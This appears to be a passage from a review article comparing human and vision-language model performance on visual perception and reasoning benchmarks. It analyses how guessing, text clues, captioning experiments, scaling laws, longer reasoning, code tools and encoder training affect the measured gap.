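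The gap between people and models can shrink as questions get harder. On VisRes Bench, it shrank by at least 19 points from Level 1 to Level 2. In chemistry, people were close to perfect at Level 1 and far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they could lead it by at most 13.3 points on predicting products. The same pattern appears across benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro trailed adults on BabyVision's basic visual tasks but led the best experts on MMMU's college-level questions.

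Guessing rates can produce a reversal even when a model reasons less well than it sees. Suppose Level 1 requires written answers, and people can solve 95% of the questions and a model 40%. Level 3 has yes-or-no questions. People can solve 80% of them and the model 30%, and both guess on the rest, so they score 90% and 65%. The model's score has risen by 25 points although it can solve fewer questions, and the gap has fallen from 55 points to 25. After correction for chance, the gap is 55 points at Level 1 and 50 at Level 3.

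When Kanade and Ganu turned one written-answer task into multiple choice, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.8%. They interpret the increase as a sign that models rely on cues in the answer options, but if there were four options, guessing alone could account for all of it. A model that could solve 23.2% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest would score 42.4%.

Their 3D version of form constancy has a related problem. The question is whether two groups of objects have the same orientations, so the answer is yes or no. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18.1% on this version, compared with 90.7% on the 2D version, which has four options. A small Llama model scored 90.0% in 3D and 22.2% in 2D. If yes and no were correct equally often, a model that ignored the images would score about 50% in 3D. Scores this far from 50% suggest that one answer was correct much more often than the other, and that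 some models tended to give it.

Guessing may also explain part of the inversion that Li and colleagues found in mathematics. GPT-4o scored 77.7% at Level 3 on deciding whether a graph shows a valid function. If that was a yes-or-no question, its accuracy after correcting for chance was 55%, still about twice its 26.3% on identifying parts of geometric figures at Level 1, so guessing does not remove the inversion in this case. LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B, one of the weakest models in the study, scored 66.7% on a similar Level 3 task, which would be 33% after the same correction.

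Text clues help models more at higher levels because reasoning questions tend to come with more text. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the task is to find where a curve crosses the horizontal axis. The equation y = log₂(x) appears next to the curve, and the model used it instead of reading the graph. In a geometry problem, the text states that two sides of a triangle are equal, which let a model calculate the angles without looking at the figure. People can use these clues too, but they gain less from them if they can already read the figure.

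Prior knowledge has a similar effect. A model that recognizes one ingredient in a reaction may recall the usual product, even if it has misread part of the diagram. The five people who took the symbol test all had advanced degrees, but not necessarily in chemistry or physics. Their lower scores at Level 3 may reflect forgotten school chemistry as much as difficulty with reasoning. In that case, the gap shrinks because the questions require more knowledge, which models have a lot of.

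The contrast between two Level 3 tasks fits this explanation. Li and colleagues took most of their chemistry questions from existing collections, and some of these may have been in the models' training data. For the physics tasks on correcting faulty diagrams, they had experts draw new diagrams with deliberate mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well at predicting reaction products, while most models failed at correcting the mechanics diagrams. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the contrast is only suggestive.

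Asking both kinds of question about the same picture removes some of these differences. Kanade and Ganu took 150 visual logic puzzles and added a question to each about what the picture shows, such as how many triangles it contains. Six of the seven models they list did better on these perception questions than on the puzzles. GPT-4o, for example, scored 42.6% on the perception questions and 33.0% on the puzzles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same on both, with 35.1% and 35.6%.

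These puzzles had answer options, while a question about the number of triangles requires a number, so guessing should have helped more on the puzzles. That makes it more likely that the models really were better at perception than at reasoning here, the opposite of the result on the symbol benchmark. But 29% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct puzzle solutions contained a perception error, so a correct answer did not always mean that the model had read the picture correctly. Kanade and Ganu report no human scores on these paired questions, so the results show how model accuracy differs between perception and reasoning, but not how the gap between models and humans changes.

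## Experiments that separate seeing, combining and reasoning

Sorting questions into tiers shows which kinds of question models get wrong, but not which step caused the error. In the earlier railway platform example, a model that wrongly answers that the train to Leeds has yet to leave may have misread the clock or the board, or it may have read both correctly and compared the times the wrong way round.

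*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the model doesn't extract from the image the fact that the answer depends on. In a process failure, the model extracts that fact but gives an answer that doesn't follow from it. Researchers can't easily observe what a model has extracted, so they ask the model about the facts separately, supply the facts as text, or have the model describe the image before it answers.

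### MathLens: three tests of the same problem

Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced MathLens, a set of 926 textbook-style geometry problems. Each problem starts as a list of formal facts, for example that angle DFB is 65° or that three points lie on a line. From that list, a program produces three tests:

1. **Perception:** the model sees the diagram and answers about seven questions, one for each fact. Each has two options, as in "Which angle has measure of 50? A. ABC B. ABD".
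2. **Reasoning:** the model gets the facts as written sentences instead of a diagram, and solves the problem.
3. **Joint:** the model sees the diagram and solves the same problem. The question omits every fact that the diagram shows, so the model can't ignore the diagram.

The reasoning and joint tests require a free-form answer. Some diagrams are deliberately out of proportion, so the model has to read the labels instead of judging angles by eye.

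On some problems, a model passes the first two tests and still fails the third. Chung and colleagues call these errors "multimodal-specific" and define them as whatever the perception and reasoning tests leave unexplained.

The table shows results for six models. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before answering. The perception column gives the lowest and highest scores across ten types of fact, such as parallel lines or equal angles.

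| Model | Perception questions | Facts as text | Facts as diagram | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 83.1–98.5% | 84.1% | 64.4% | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 91.8–98.5% | 82.3% | 72.7% | 9.6 |
| o3 | 92.8–100% | 74.5% | 61.4% | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3–95.0% | 49.1% | 39.1% | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.0–86.6% | 38.9% | 33.2% | 5.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Base | 52.3–90.1% | 40.0% | 44.7% | −4.7 |

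When o3 was given all the facts in text, it still failed about a quarter of the problems, so the reasoning alone was too hard for it on those problems. Its accuracy fell another 13 points when it had to get the facts from the diagram. GLM-4.1V-9B-Base did better with the diagram than with text, so text is not always the easier format.

MathLens has no human score and, like HumanSightBench, includes only problems that people had solved. The results help locate the models' errors but don't measure how far the models are behind people.

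### What the joint score should be

Suppose a model passes the perception test on 90% of problems and the reasoning test on 80%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it passes both on 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of problems, so these failures alone would explain a joint score of 72%. If the joint score were 60%, the 12-point shortfall would suggest that the model has trouble using what it sees while it reasons.

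The failures may not be independent. If the model fails the reasoning test on every problem where it fails the perception test, it passes both on 80% of problems. If it never fails both tests on the same problem, it passes both on 70%. A joint score of 60% therefore leaves a remainder of at least 10% of problems, and at least 20% if the failures overlap completely. Even a joint score of 72% could leave a remainder of 8% or more.

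o3's overall scores don't show whether combining perception and reasoning causes additional errors. It averaged 95.7% across ten types of perception question. If a problem has seven facts and mistakes are independent, o3 would read all seven correctly on 73.5% of problems. Multiplying that by its 74.5% score on the reasoning test predicts a joint score of 55%, below its actual 61.4%. If its reading mistakes all fall on the same few problems, it would read everything correctly on 95.7% of them, and the predicted joint score would be 71%, above the actual score.

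Mistakes sometimes cluster. *Seeing Without Understanding*, which tested models on board games, found that when a model misreads a board, it tends to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction. Researchers therefore have to compare the three tests problem by problem, as Chung and colleagues did, instead of multiplying their averages.

Even then, the remainder can contain ordinary reading mistakes, because each perception question has only two options. A model that can read 80% of the facts and guesses the rest scores 90% on the perception questions. With seven independent facts per problem, it answers all seven questions correctly on 48% of problems but has read all seven facts on only 21%, so more than half of the problems with seven correct answers include a lucky guess. Chung and colleagues also tried four options and reached broadly the same conclusions, but weaker models then showed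 stronger preferences for certain option positions.

Unstable answers can also inflate the remainder. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any written problem on each try, it will fail, on average, a fifth of the problems it solved the first time when it retries them. Chung and colleagues ran most models with settings that give the same answer to the same prompt each time, but replacing sentences with a diagram changes the prompt, which may be enough to flip a borderline answer.

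Chung and colleagues found that as models improve at perception and reasoning, a growing share of their errors is attributed to neither. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that passed the separate tests of both skills on every problem could make only errors of this kind. The trend alone does not show that models are getting worse at combining the two.

### Describing each picture first

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argued that much of what looks like weak reasoning on visual puzzles is weak perception. They used three benchmarks in which the solver works out a rule from examples:

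- Mini-ARC has small coloured grids in the style of ARC, the benchmark series that includes ARC-AGI-2.
- Bongard-LOGO shows two sets of line drawings, and the solver has to find the concept that only one set shares.
- ACRE shows which groups of objects make a board light up, and the solver predicts what new groups will do.

In the ordinary test, a model sees all the images and answers. In the two-stage test, it first describes each image separately, with instructions to note features such as objects, colours and shapes. It then solves the puzzle using both the images and its descriptions. Because the model sees only one image at a time when writing the descriptions, they can't contain a rule that links several images.

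Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 50 to 100 tasks per benchmark and assigned each failure to perception or reasoning. The arrows in the table show the change from the ordinary test to the two-stage test.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Perception errors in sample | Reasoning errors in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% → 20.13% | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 |
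| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% → 73% | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% → 34.5% | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 |

Success rose by 11 to 13 points on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues classified 103 of the 120 failures in the ordinary test as perception errors. But they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a model that misread a grid and would also have missed the rule counts only under perception. The two-stage test exposed some of these hidden reasoning errors. Perception errors fell by 41, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34, so total failures fell by only 24.

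In a further test on ACRE, LLaVA-1.5's success rate rose from 34.5% to 82.5% when it used puzzle descriptions written by the stronger GPT-4o. That is close to the 93% GPT-4o scored without descriptions. This is strong evidence that perception explains most of the difference between these two models on ACRE, but weaker evidence about the gap between models and people, because the experiment included no human participants. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o failed about 80% of the puzzles even with descriptions.

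Wang and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to better perception. But in the same-model tests, the model that wrote the descriptions was the one that had failed without them, so it could already perceive what it described. It had failed to use that information when it was given all the images at once. The instruction to describe objects may also help with the reasoning, since grouping a grid's cells into a few objects is often a large part of solving an ARC puzzle.

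In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment but drew a different conclusion. Their tasks show everyday objects in one of four positions and ask about an object's category or location, sometimes across several images. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B worked from its own captions instead of the images, its accuracy rose by an average of 18.3 points on location tasks and 3.5 points on category tasks. They concluded that the model often has the visual information but has difficulty integrating it into its reasoning.

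Captions helped less when the images were kept alongside them. On tasks that required picking out an object by its category, accuracy was 55.9% with images alone, 77.9% with captions alone and 54.1% with both. Wang and colleagues also kept the images, so their gains might have been larger with captions alone, though they used different models and puzzles.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) uses a similar control for maths problems. A model gets each problem as text, as an image of that text, or as text it has extracted from the image. A model that does poorly when working directly from the image but well with its own extracted text can both read the problem and do the maths.

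### Recognizing the evidence and missing the answer

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, by the developers of the video benchmark EscherVerse, tests whether models can see what the benchmark's questions depend on. People were 33 points ahead of the best model on EscherVerse. The paper pairs 200 of the benchmark's questions with simpler control questions about the same video frames. The controls cover things a solver has to recognize first, such as whether an object is present, what action is taking place or how two things are positioned.

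Six of the seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the controls correctly, which was 32.5 to 50.5 points above their accuracy on the full questions. These models often recognized a necessary part of the scene but still got the full question wrong. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored 40.5% on the controls and 38.0% on the full questions, so perception remains a limit for it.

However, each control tests only one prerequisite, and a question may have several. If a question depended on three visual facts and a model recognized each one 80% of the time, independently, it would recognize all three on only 51% of questions. A drop of about 29 points could occur without any reasoning failure. Explaining a drop of 50 points this way would take five or six such facts, which seems a lot for most questions. If the controls were easier to guess than the full questions, guessing would also explain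 part of the difference.

The EscherVerse team also classified 300 errors from three models. Two people who did not know which model had made each error labelled them independently, agreeing on 79.3%, and a third settled the disagreements. After weighting for the sampling, the shares were:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Locating things in space and time | 28.8% |
| Viewpoint or frame of reference | 23.7% |
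| Predicting physical events | 14.2% |
| Perception or recognition | 12.1% |
| Ambiguous question | 9.6% |
| Linking actions to goals | 7.4% |
| Answer format | 4.1% |

Losing track of where an object is could also count as a perception error, which would raise perception's share of the errors from 12.1% to 40.9%. That would still be less than half, and far below the 86% found on the ordinary test using Wang and colleagues' labels.

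*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) set a stricter prerequisite in its test of nine models that take audio as well as video. The researchers took single-fact questions that all nine models had answered correctly and built new questions that combine those facts in two or three steps. Average accuracy was 64.1% on the two-step questions and 62.3% on the three-step questions. Because all nine models had to be right, it is unlikely that many of the single-fact answers were lucky.

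Adding a third step lowered accuracy by less than two points. If each step had the same independent chance of success, 64.1% accuracy on two-step questions would imply about 51% on three-step questions. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from having to combine facts at all, unless the three-step questions were easier in some other way.

*Compose and Fuse* (2025) tested a different kind of combining, in which each question required three facts. The researchers gave all three facts in one type of input or spread them over several, such as text and images. Every model did worse with the facts spread out than with all three in the type of input it handled worst. If weak perception of one input were the only problem, the mixed score should lie between the best and worst single-input scores. The result is good evidence that combining inputs is itself difficult for models.

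Models can also fail to combine facts within one image. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) uses grids that contain several numerical, categorical and relational facts, which together determine a valid set of items. It checks a model's choice only on grids where the model has recovered every fact, so a wrong choice can't come from a fact the model failed to report.

### Correct descriptions and correct answers

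*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) included newer models. Its benchmark consists of 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests. For 209 of them, a written description can give all the information needed to solve the puzzle without revealing the rule or the answer. In this diagnostic set, a model describes each puzzle and then answers it in the same response. GPT-5.2 judged each description against a human-verified reference, and agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of all descriptions.

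The last column of the table follows from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct descriptions | Correct answers when description was correct | Correct answers when description was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% (43 of 184) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% (18 of 79) |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% (2 of 16) |
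| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% (27 of 30) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% (28 of 32) |

The three older models usually answered wrongly when their description of the puzzle was faulty, as would be expected if misreading the puzzle caused the mistake. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost as likely to answer correctly with a faulty description as with a correct one.

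Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn against treating the description as a record of what the model perceived, because it can leave out a detail that the model has seen and used, and these newer models may also work out the answer before they write the description. The judge also makes mistakes. It disagreed with human annotators on about 13 of Claude Opus 5's 209 descriptions.

The three strongest models missed about 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. People missed 2% to 3% in the same three categories of natural-image puzzle, though on a larger pool that was not limited to the diagnostic set. Correcting the models' descriptions would therefore probably not be enough for them to match people, even on puzzles that are easy to put into words.

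Giving models the verified description along with the image produces similar results. On sequence puzzles, the description raised LLaVA's accuracy by 41.7 points and Qwen's by 28.4, but GPT-4o's by only 3.3. Even then, GPT-4o missed 10% to 17% of the puzzles in each category. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not run this test on the two newest models.

The diagnostic set leaves out puzzles about rotation and 3D shapes because a written description would lose too much detail or reveal the transformation. On the natural-image versions of these puzzles, OpenAI's o3 gained about 50 points when it could run code to crop, rotate and process the images. Its score on figure rotation rose from 40.2% to 91.8%. The tools also gave o3 more computation, so the gain doesn't show whether its original problem was seeing the shapes or turning them mentally. Even so, the gain shows that results from puzzles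 that can be described in words may not apply to spatial ones.

### Correct answers that rest on misperception

Kanade and Ganu read Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning on visual logic puzzles and found perception errors in 29% of its correct answers. The model answered 41% of the 150 puzzles correctly, and only 54.8% of those answers contained no errors in perception, reasoning or arithmetic.

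These percentages are based on 62 correct answers, of which 18 contained a perception error and 34 contained no errors. With so few answers, the true share with a perception error could plausibly be from 19% to 41%.

Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. If every puzzle had four options, a model that could solve 21% of them and guessed on the rest would score 41%. About half of its correct answers would then be guesses, close to the 45% that contained an error. In other cases, the model may have misread a detail that did not affect the answer. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the VRIQ results suggest the same is true of descriptions.

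VRIQ's diagnostic set allows a rough comparison. Faulty descriptions accompanied 43 of LLaVA's 56 correct answers (77%), 2 of GPT-4o's 177 (1%) and 27 of Claude Opus 5's 190 (14%). Because the rate varies this much, the 29% from one model on one set of puzzles should not be used as a general rate.

Such cases also make the human–model gap harder to interpret. If some of a model's correct answers rest on misreadings, its accuracy overstates how well it reads images. People can also guess, but when they score close to 100%, few of their correct answers can be lucky guesses.

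### Perception or inference?

Wang and colleagues blame perception for most failures. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues similarly blame the step of turning what the model sees into symbols, because models in their VisRes tests reasoned well from symbolic text descriptions but poorly from the pictures. The results from EscherVerse and from multi-step questions suggest instead that models can still fail after recognizing the relevant facts.

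Part of this disagreement is about terminology. When a model fails with images but succeeds with its own descriptions, Wang and colleagues call the failure perceptual, while Weng and colleagues call it a failure of integration. The experiments all show that the model could extract the information under some conditions but did not use it under others.

Where models fail also depends on the task. GPT-4o described 92.3% of the puzzles in VRIQ's diagnostic set correctly, yet 39 of its 44 sampled failures on Mini-ARC began with a misread grid. Mini-ARC depends on the exact position of every coloured cell, while the VRIQ puzzles show everyday objects that are easier to name. On EscherVerse, recognizing the objects is often easier than working out how they will move or how the scene looks from another position.

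Weaker models have more trouble with perception. Qwen3-VL-2B struggled with EscherVerse's controls, and LLaVA described only 12% of the VRIQ puzzles correctly. Stronger models make fewer perceptual errors, so a larger share of their mistakes occurs after they have perceived the input adequately. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably overstate how much perception limits the best models at the end of 2026.

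Turning an image into text can also make a problem easier in ways unrelated to vision. MathLens's written version lists the relevant facts, so the solver doesn't have to find them in a diagram. But text can make a problem harder too. Wang and colleagues point out that people find an ARC puzzle much harder as rows of numbers than as coloured grids. A higher score with text therefore reflects both the removal of the visual work and the change in the problem's form.

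Weng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same tasks with images, with its own captions and with fully accurate captions, which helps separate these effects.

| Location tasks | Images | Own captions | Accurate captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple perception | 44.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Most complex reasoning | 29.3% | 46.7% | 61.3% |

On the simple tasks, accurate captions removed almost every error, so nearly all of the model's errors there came from seeing and combining. The model's own captions produced about half of that improvement, and the rest required correcting what it had misread. On the most complex tasks, the model still failed 39% of the time with accurate captions, so reasoning explains a large share of its errors there.

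People scored 75% (±13 points) on the most complex tasks. The human–model gap was therefore about 46 points with images, 28 with the model's own captions and 14 with accurate captions. Most of the gap on these tasks came from extracting information from the images and putting it into a form the model could use, although many of the model's errors remained when accurate captions replaced the images.

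## Whether scale, longer reasoning, training and time close the gap

A gap is persistent if it remains when models get larger, reason for longer or receive more training, and when newer models replace them. On tests of basic visual skills, larger size, longer reasoning and more training have mostly produced small gains. Code tools and training the part of the model that processes images have helped more, but both have limits. Newer models have improved much more.

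### A formula with an error floor

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, measured how a VLM's errors change as two things grow. One is the language backbone, the part that reasons and writes the answer. The other is the number of visual tokens that the backbone receives from an image. They fitted this formula:

error = *e* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*R*ᵝ

The error is the share of questions that the model gets wrong, and the three terms on the right divide it up:

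- *e* is the error floor, which would remain however large the backbone became and however many visual tokens it received.
- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the error that a larger backbone can remove. *N* is the number of parameters in the backbone, *A* sets the size of the term, and α sets how fast it shrinks. Doubling *N* divides the term by 2ᵅ.
- *B*/*R*ᵝ is the error that more visual tokens can remove. *R* is the number of tokens, and *B* and β work like *A* and α.

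For Qwen3-VL on TreeBench, a benchmark about small objects in cluttered scenes, the fitted error floor is 40%. With a backbone of 6.6 billion parameters and 1,135 visual tokens, the other two terms add 3.3 and 12.1 points, for a total error of about 55%. Doubling either the backbone or the number of tokens would reduce the error by about 1.4 points.

The formula assumes that a larger backbone removes the same amount of error at every image size. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version in which the two effects multiply, but its squared error was 53% higher.

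The data come from 26 open models in five series of the InternVL and QwenVL families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks of high-resolution images, including V\* and MME-RealWorld, with the images resized to six sizes, or seven for one benchmark. This gives 25 combinations of benchmark and image size for each model, or 650 error rates in total. A separate fit for each series on each benchmark accounts for about 90% of the variation in these error rates.

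### Reading the floors

To compare perception with reasoning, Zhao and colleagues split the benchmarks by task and made 40 further fits. The mean floor, the share of answers predicted to stay wrong at unlimited scale, was 15.5% for reasoning and 7.3% for perception. But both medians were 0.1%, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed.

The difference in means therefore comes from a minority of fits. Floors of 0.20 or more occurred in 5 of the 15 reasoning fits and 5 of the 25 perception fits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mean floor was higher for reasoning in all five series, but all five were tested on the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than five independent results.

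Scaling can be an impractical way to remove errors even when the fitted error floor is near zero. Qwen2.5-VL has a fitted floor of 0.1% on MME-RealWorld, but its error falls slowly as visual tokens increase (β = 0.075). At 1,135 visual tokens its error is about 60%, and halving that would take roughly 10,000 times as many tokens.

A high floor can be equally misleading, because the formula can fit similar results with either a high floor or a very slow decline, as with the three InternVL series on MME-RealWorld. The table leaves out the visual-token term.

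| Series | Fitted floor | Backbone term at 6.6 billion parameters | α | Floor plus backbone term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 0.1% | 52.7% | 0.058 | 52.8% |
| InternVL3 | 36% | 12.0% | 0.194 | 48.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 46% | 0.8% | 1.203 | 46.8% |

The floors differ by 46 points, but the sums differ by only 6. The newest series would look much worse than the oldest if judged by its floor alone. Some floor estimates are also very imprecise. When Zhao and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled sets of images, the 95% interval for Qwen3-VL's floor on TreeBench ran from 0.1% to 52%.

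### Questions that stay wrong

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on individual questions without extrapolating a curve. They followed each of 3,978 questions through the model and image sizes tested in each series, which gave 19,890 trajectories. Average accuracy was below 20% in 30.7% of these trajectories. The share was 42.2% for reasoning questions and 26.5% for perception questions.

Because the 20% limit applies to an average, the largest models could have solved some of these questions, but they rarely did. Of the 5,392 such trajectories checked, 85.3% still had accuracy below 20% in the quarter of tests with the most computation, and only 6.6% reached 50%.

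On a question with four options, an average below 20% is worse than guessing, which suggests that models kept choosing a wrong option. Some of these questions may have errors in the answer key. The study has no human scores, so neither the floors nor the 30.7% measures a human–model gap.

About 18% of questions fell below the limit in all five series. On average, then, roughly two-fifths of the questions that one series mostly failed were easier for at least one other series. Differences in training or design can evidently help on questions where a larger model does not.

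### Why these floors do not limit frontier models

The fits cover models with up to 72 billion parameters, and each series has only four or six models. A floor is an estimate for a model of infinite size, far outside that range. Zhao and colleagues do not extend their findings on persistent errors to other architectures or untested sizes.

The test conditions also differ from how people use frontier models. The prompts asked for a single letter and answers were limited to 48 tokens, which left almost no room for written reasoning. The models could not zoom in or run code. Newer generations of models also have new training data and often process images differently, but the formula includes only backbone size and the number of visual tokens. A frontier model could therefore do much better than the fitted floors without contradicting the study.

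Within a model series, however, direct comparisons consistently show that size alone closes little of the gap. On BabyVision, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL scored 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion, while adults scored 94.1%.

### Longer reasoning

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a benchmark of 1,505 visual puzzles such as spotting differences between pictures, solving Sudokus and working out where a photograph was taken. Ten graduate students, each answering the kinds of questions they were good at, together scored 71.4%. GPT-5-mini was tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

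| Effort | Overall | Counting patterns | Board games | 3D space | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.1% | 15.2% | 30.4% | 30.8% | 15.0% |
| Medium | 31.8% | 32.6% | 36.3% | 28.5% | 12.5% |
| High | 33.2% | 37.0% | 42.2% | 26.9% | 8.0% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced the gap from 43.3 points to 38.2, with most of the improvement between low and medium. Extra effort helped with counting, which is mostly perception, but not with Sudoku, which requires a lot of reasoning, so the effect doesn't follow the tiers neatly. GPT-4o does not reason at length by default, and asking it to work step by step raised its score by only 1.1 points overall.

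Longer reasoning helps even less on ActiveVision, the benchmark of puzzles that require looking back at an image many times. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at every available effort level. From the lowest level to the highest, the cost per puzzle rose nearly a hundredfold, while the number of puzzles solved rose from two of 85 (2.4%) to nine (10.6%). GPT-5.5 also solved two puzzles without an image. Claude Fable 5 did not improve when they spent 31 times as much per puzzle.

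The models' wrong answers help explain why. On three tasks that involve following a path and listing what it passes, models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, and none of the 18 test runs produced a fully correct list. A model that loses the path at the start has little to gain from reasoning about the rest of it. The early errors also suggest that strict scoring of long answers isn't the main cause of the gap on these tasks. If small, independent mistakes had accumulated along the path, many answers would have started well and failed later.

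### Code tools

Zhang and colleagues also gave three models a sandbox where they could write and run code to crop, measure and process the images. This helped far more than additional reasoning.

| Model | Without tools | With code tools | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 71.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 45.5 |

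Tools halved Claude Fable 5's gap without further training. They also changed the ranking, since GPT-5.5 was ahead without tools and Claude Fable 5 was ahead with them.

The gains were largest on comparison tasks, such as finding copies of a shape, where a program can cut out the template and measure the candidates. The three agents solved 43% to 66% of these puzzles. On path-following tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 1 of 25 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 3 and Claude Fable 5 solved 10. None of the agents correctly counted the loops in any tangle of ropes.

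Code often failed on realistic textures, and the agents did not always detect the failure. In one hedge maze, an agent converted the picture to black and white, which turned a shadowed piece of hedge into an open corridor, and then accepted a route through the hedge. A person comparing the route with the original picture would probably have caught the mistake, so even an agent with tools needs vision good enough to check its own work.

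Whether these gains count as closing the gap depends on what the score is meant to show. The score with tools is the relevant one for someone who wants the puzzle solved, although the agents took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per puzzle, while people took about half a minute. The score without tools is more informative about the model's own visual ability.

### Training on visual tasks

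Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, could improve basic visual skills. They collected 1,400 training questions using much the same method as for BabyVision and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on them for about three days. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, which closed about 6% of its 81-point gap to adults.

After training, accuracy on logic patterns rose from 11.9% to 26.2%, but accuracy on visual tracking, such as following a line through a tangle, fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The drop is small enough to be noise, but training clearly did not help much with tracking. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly improves reasoning in words, and that following a line is hard to put into words. The experiment was small, and its training questions were easier for the model than BabyVision's,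 so it doesn't show how much a larger effort could achieve.

Kanade and Ganu report a gain of about 11% from fine-tuning on their benchmark Do You See Me, which they call modest. Adding 11 percentage points to the best model's average would still leave a gap of about 30 points.

Training can have a much larger effect when it changes how the model processes images. *Position* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry*, used four kinds of image: words hidden in scenes, distorted 3D letters, colour-blindness tests and merged Chinese characters. Fifteen models scored close to zero, and most still did with 32 attempts at each image. Qwen2.5-VL scored zero with both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

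Gao and colleagues then trained different parts of the 7-billion-parameter version. The vision encoder turns the image into numbers, the adapter converts those numbers into a form the language backbone can use, and the backbone writes the answer. The table gives first-attempt accuracy for three of the tasks.

| Part trained | Hidden words | 3D letters | Colour-blindness tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
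| Language backbone | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Adapter | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Vision encoder | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| All parts | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

Training only the vision encoder worked about as well as training the whole model, while training only the language backbone barely helped. Gao and colleagues conclude that the encoder discards details that later reasoning can't recover. This fits the small gains from longer reasoning on ActiveVision, where the model also seems to lack the visual information it needs.

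But the improvement did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style. The trained encoder may have memorized patterns specific to these tasks without learning to detect fine detail in general. In the same study, shrinking the images raised accuracy on the hidden words. This complicates the explanation, because it suggests that the encoder can pass on some of the needed information at the right image size. An agent that resized images might therefore solve some of these tasks without new training.

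### Scores over time

The changes described so far mostly start from an existing model. Comparing successive models on the same test gives a different picture.

Scores have risen fastest on ARC-AGI-3, the collection of computer games without instructions. Frontier models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026, according to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

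ARC Prize's change to the scoring rule was far too small to explain the rise. But the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows how much the setup around a model can affect its results.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on interactive games on coloured grids, not on finding a small object in a photograph or following a rope through a tangle. The result shows that a very large gap can close within eight months, but is weak evidence that the gaps on BabyVision or ActiveVision have closed at the same rate.

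*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* tested models from several generations on the same still-image questions from VisReason. The table lists five of these models by release date.

| Model | Release | Overall | Gap in points | Geolocation | Spot the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 15.6% | 55.8 | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 27.3% | 44.1 | 55.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 33.2% | 38.2 | 66.5% | 2.8% |
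| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 47.5% | 23.9 | 76.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 35.5% | 35.9 | 52.5% | 4.7% |
| People | – | 71.4% | – | 80.0% | 77.4% |

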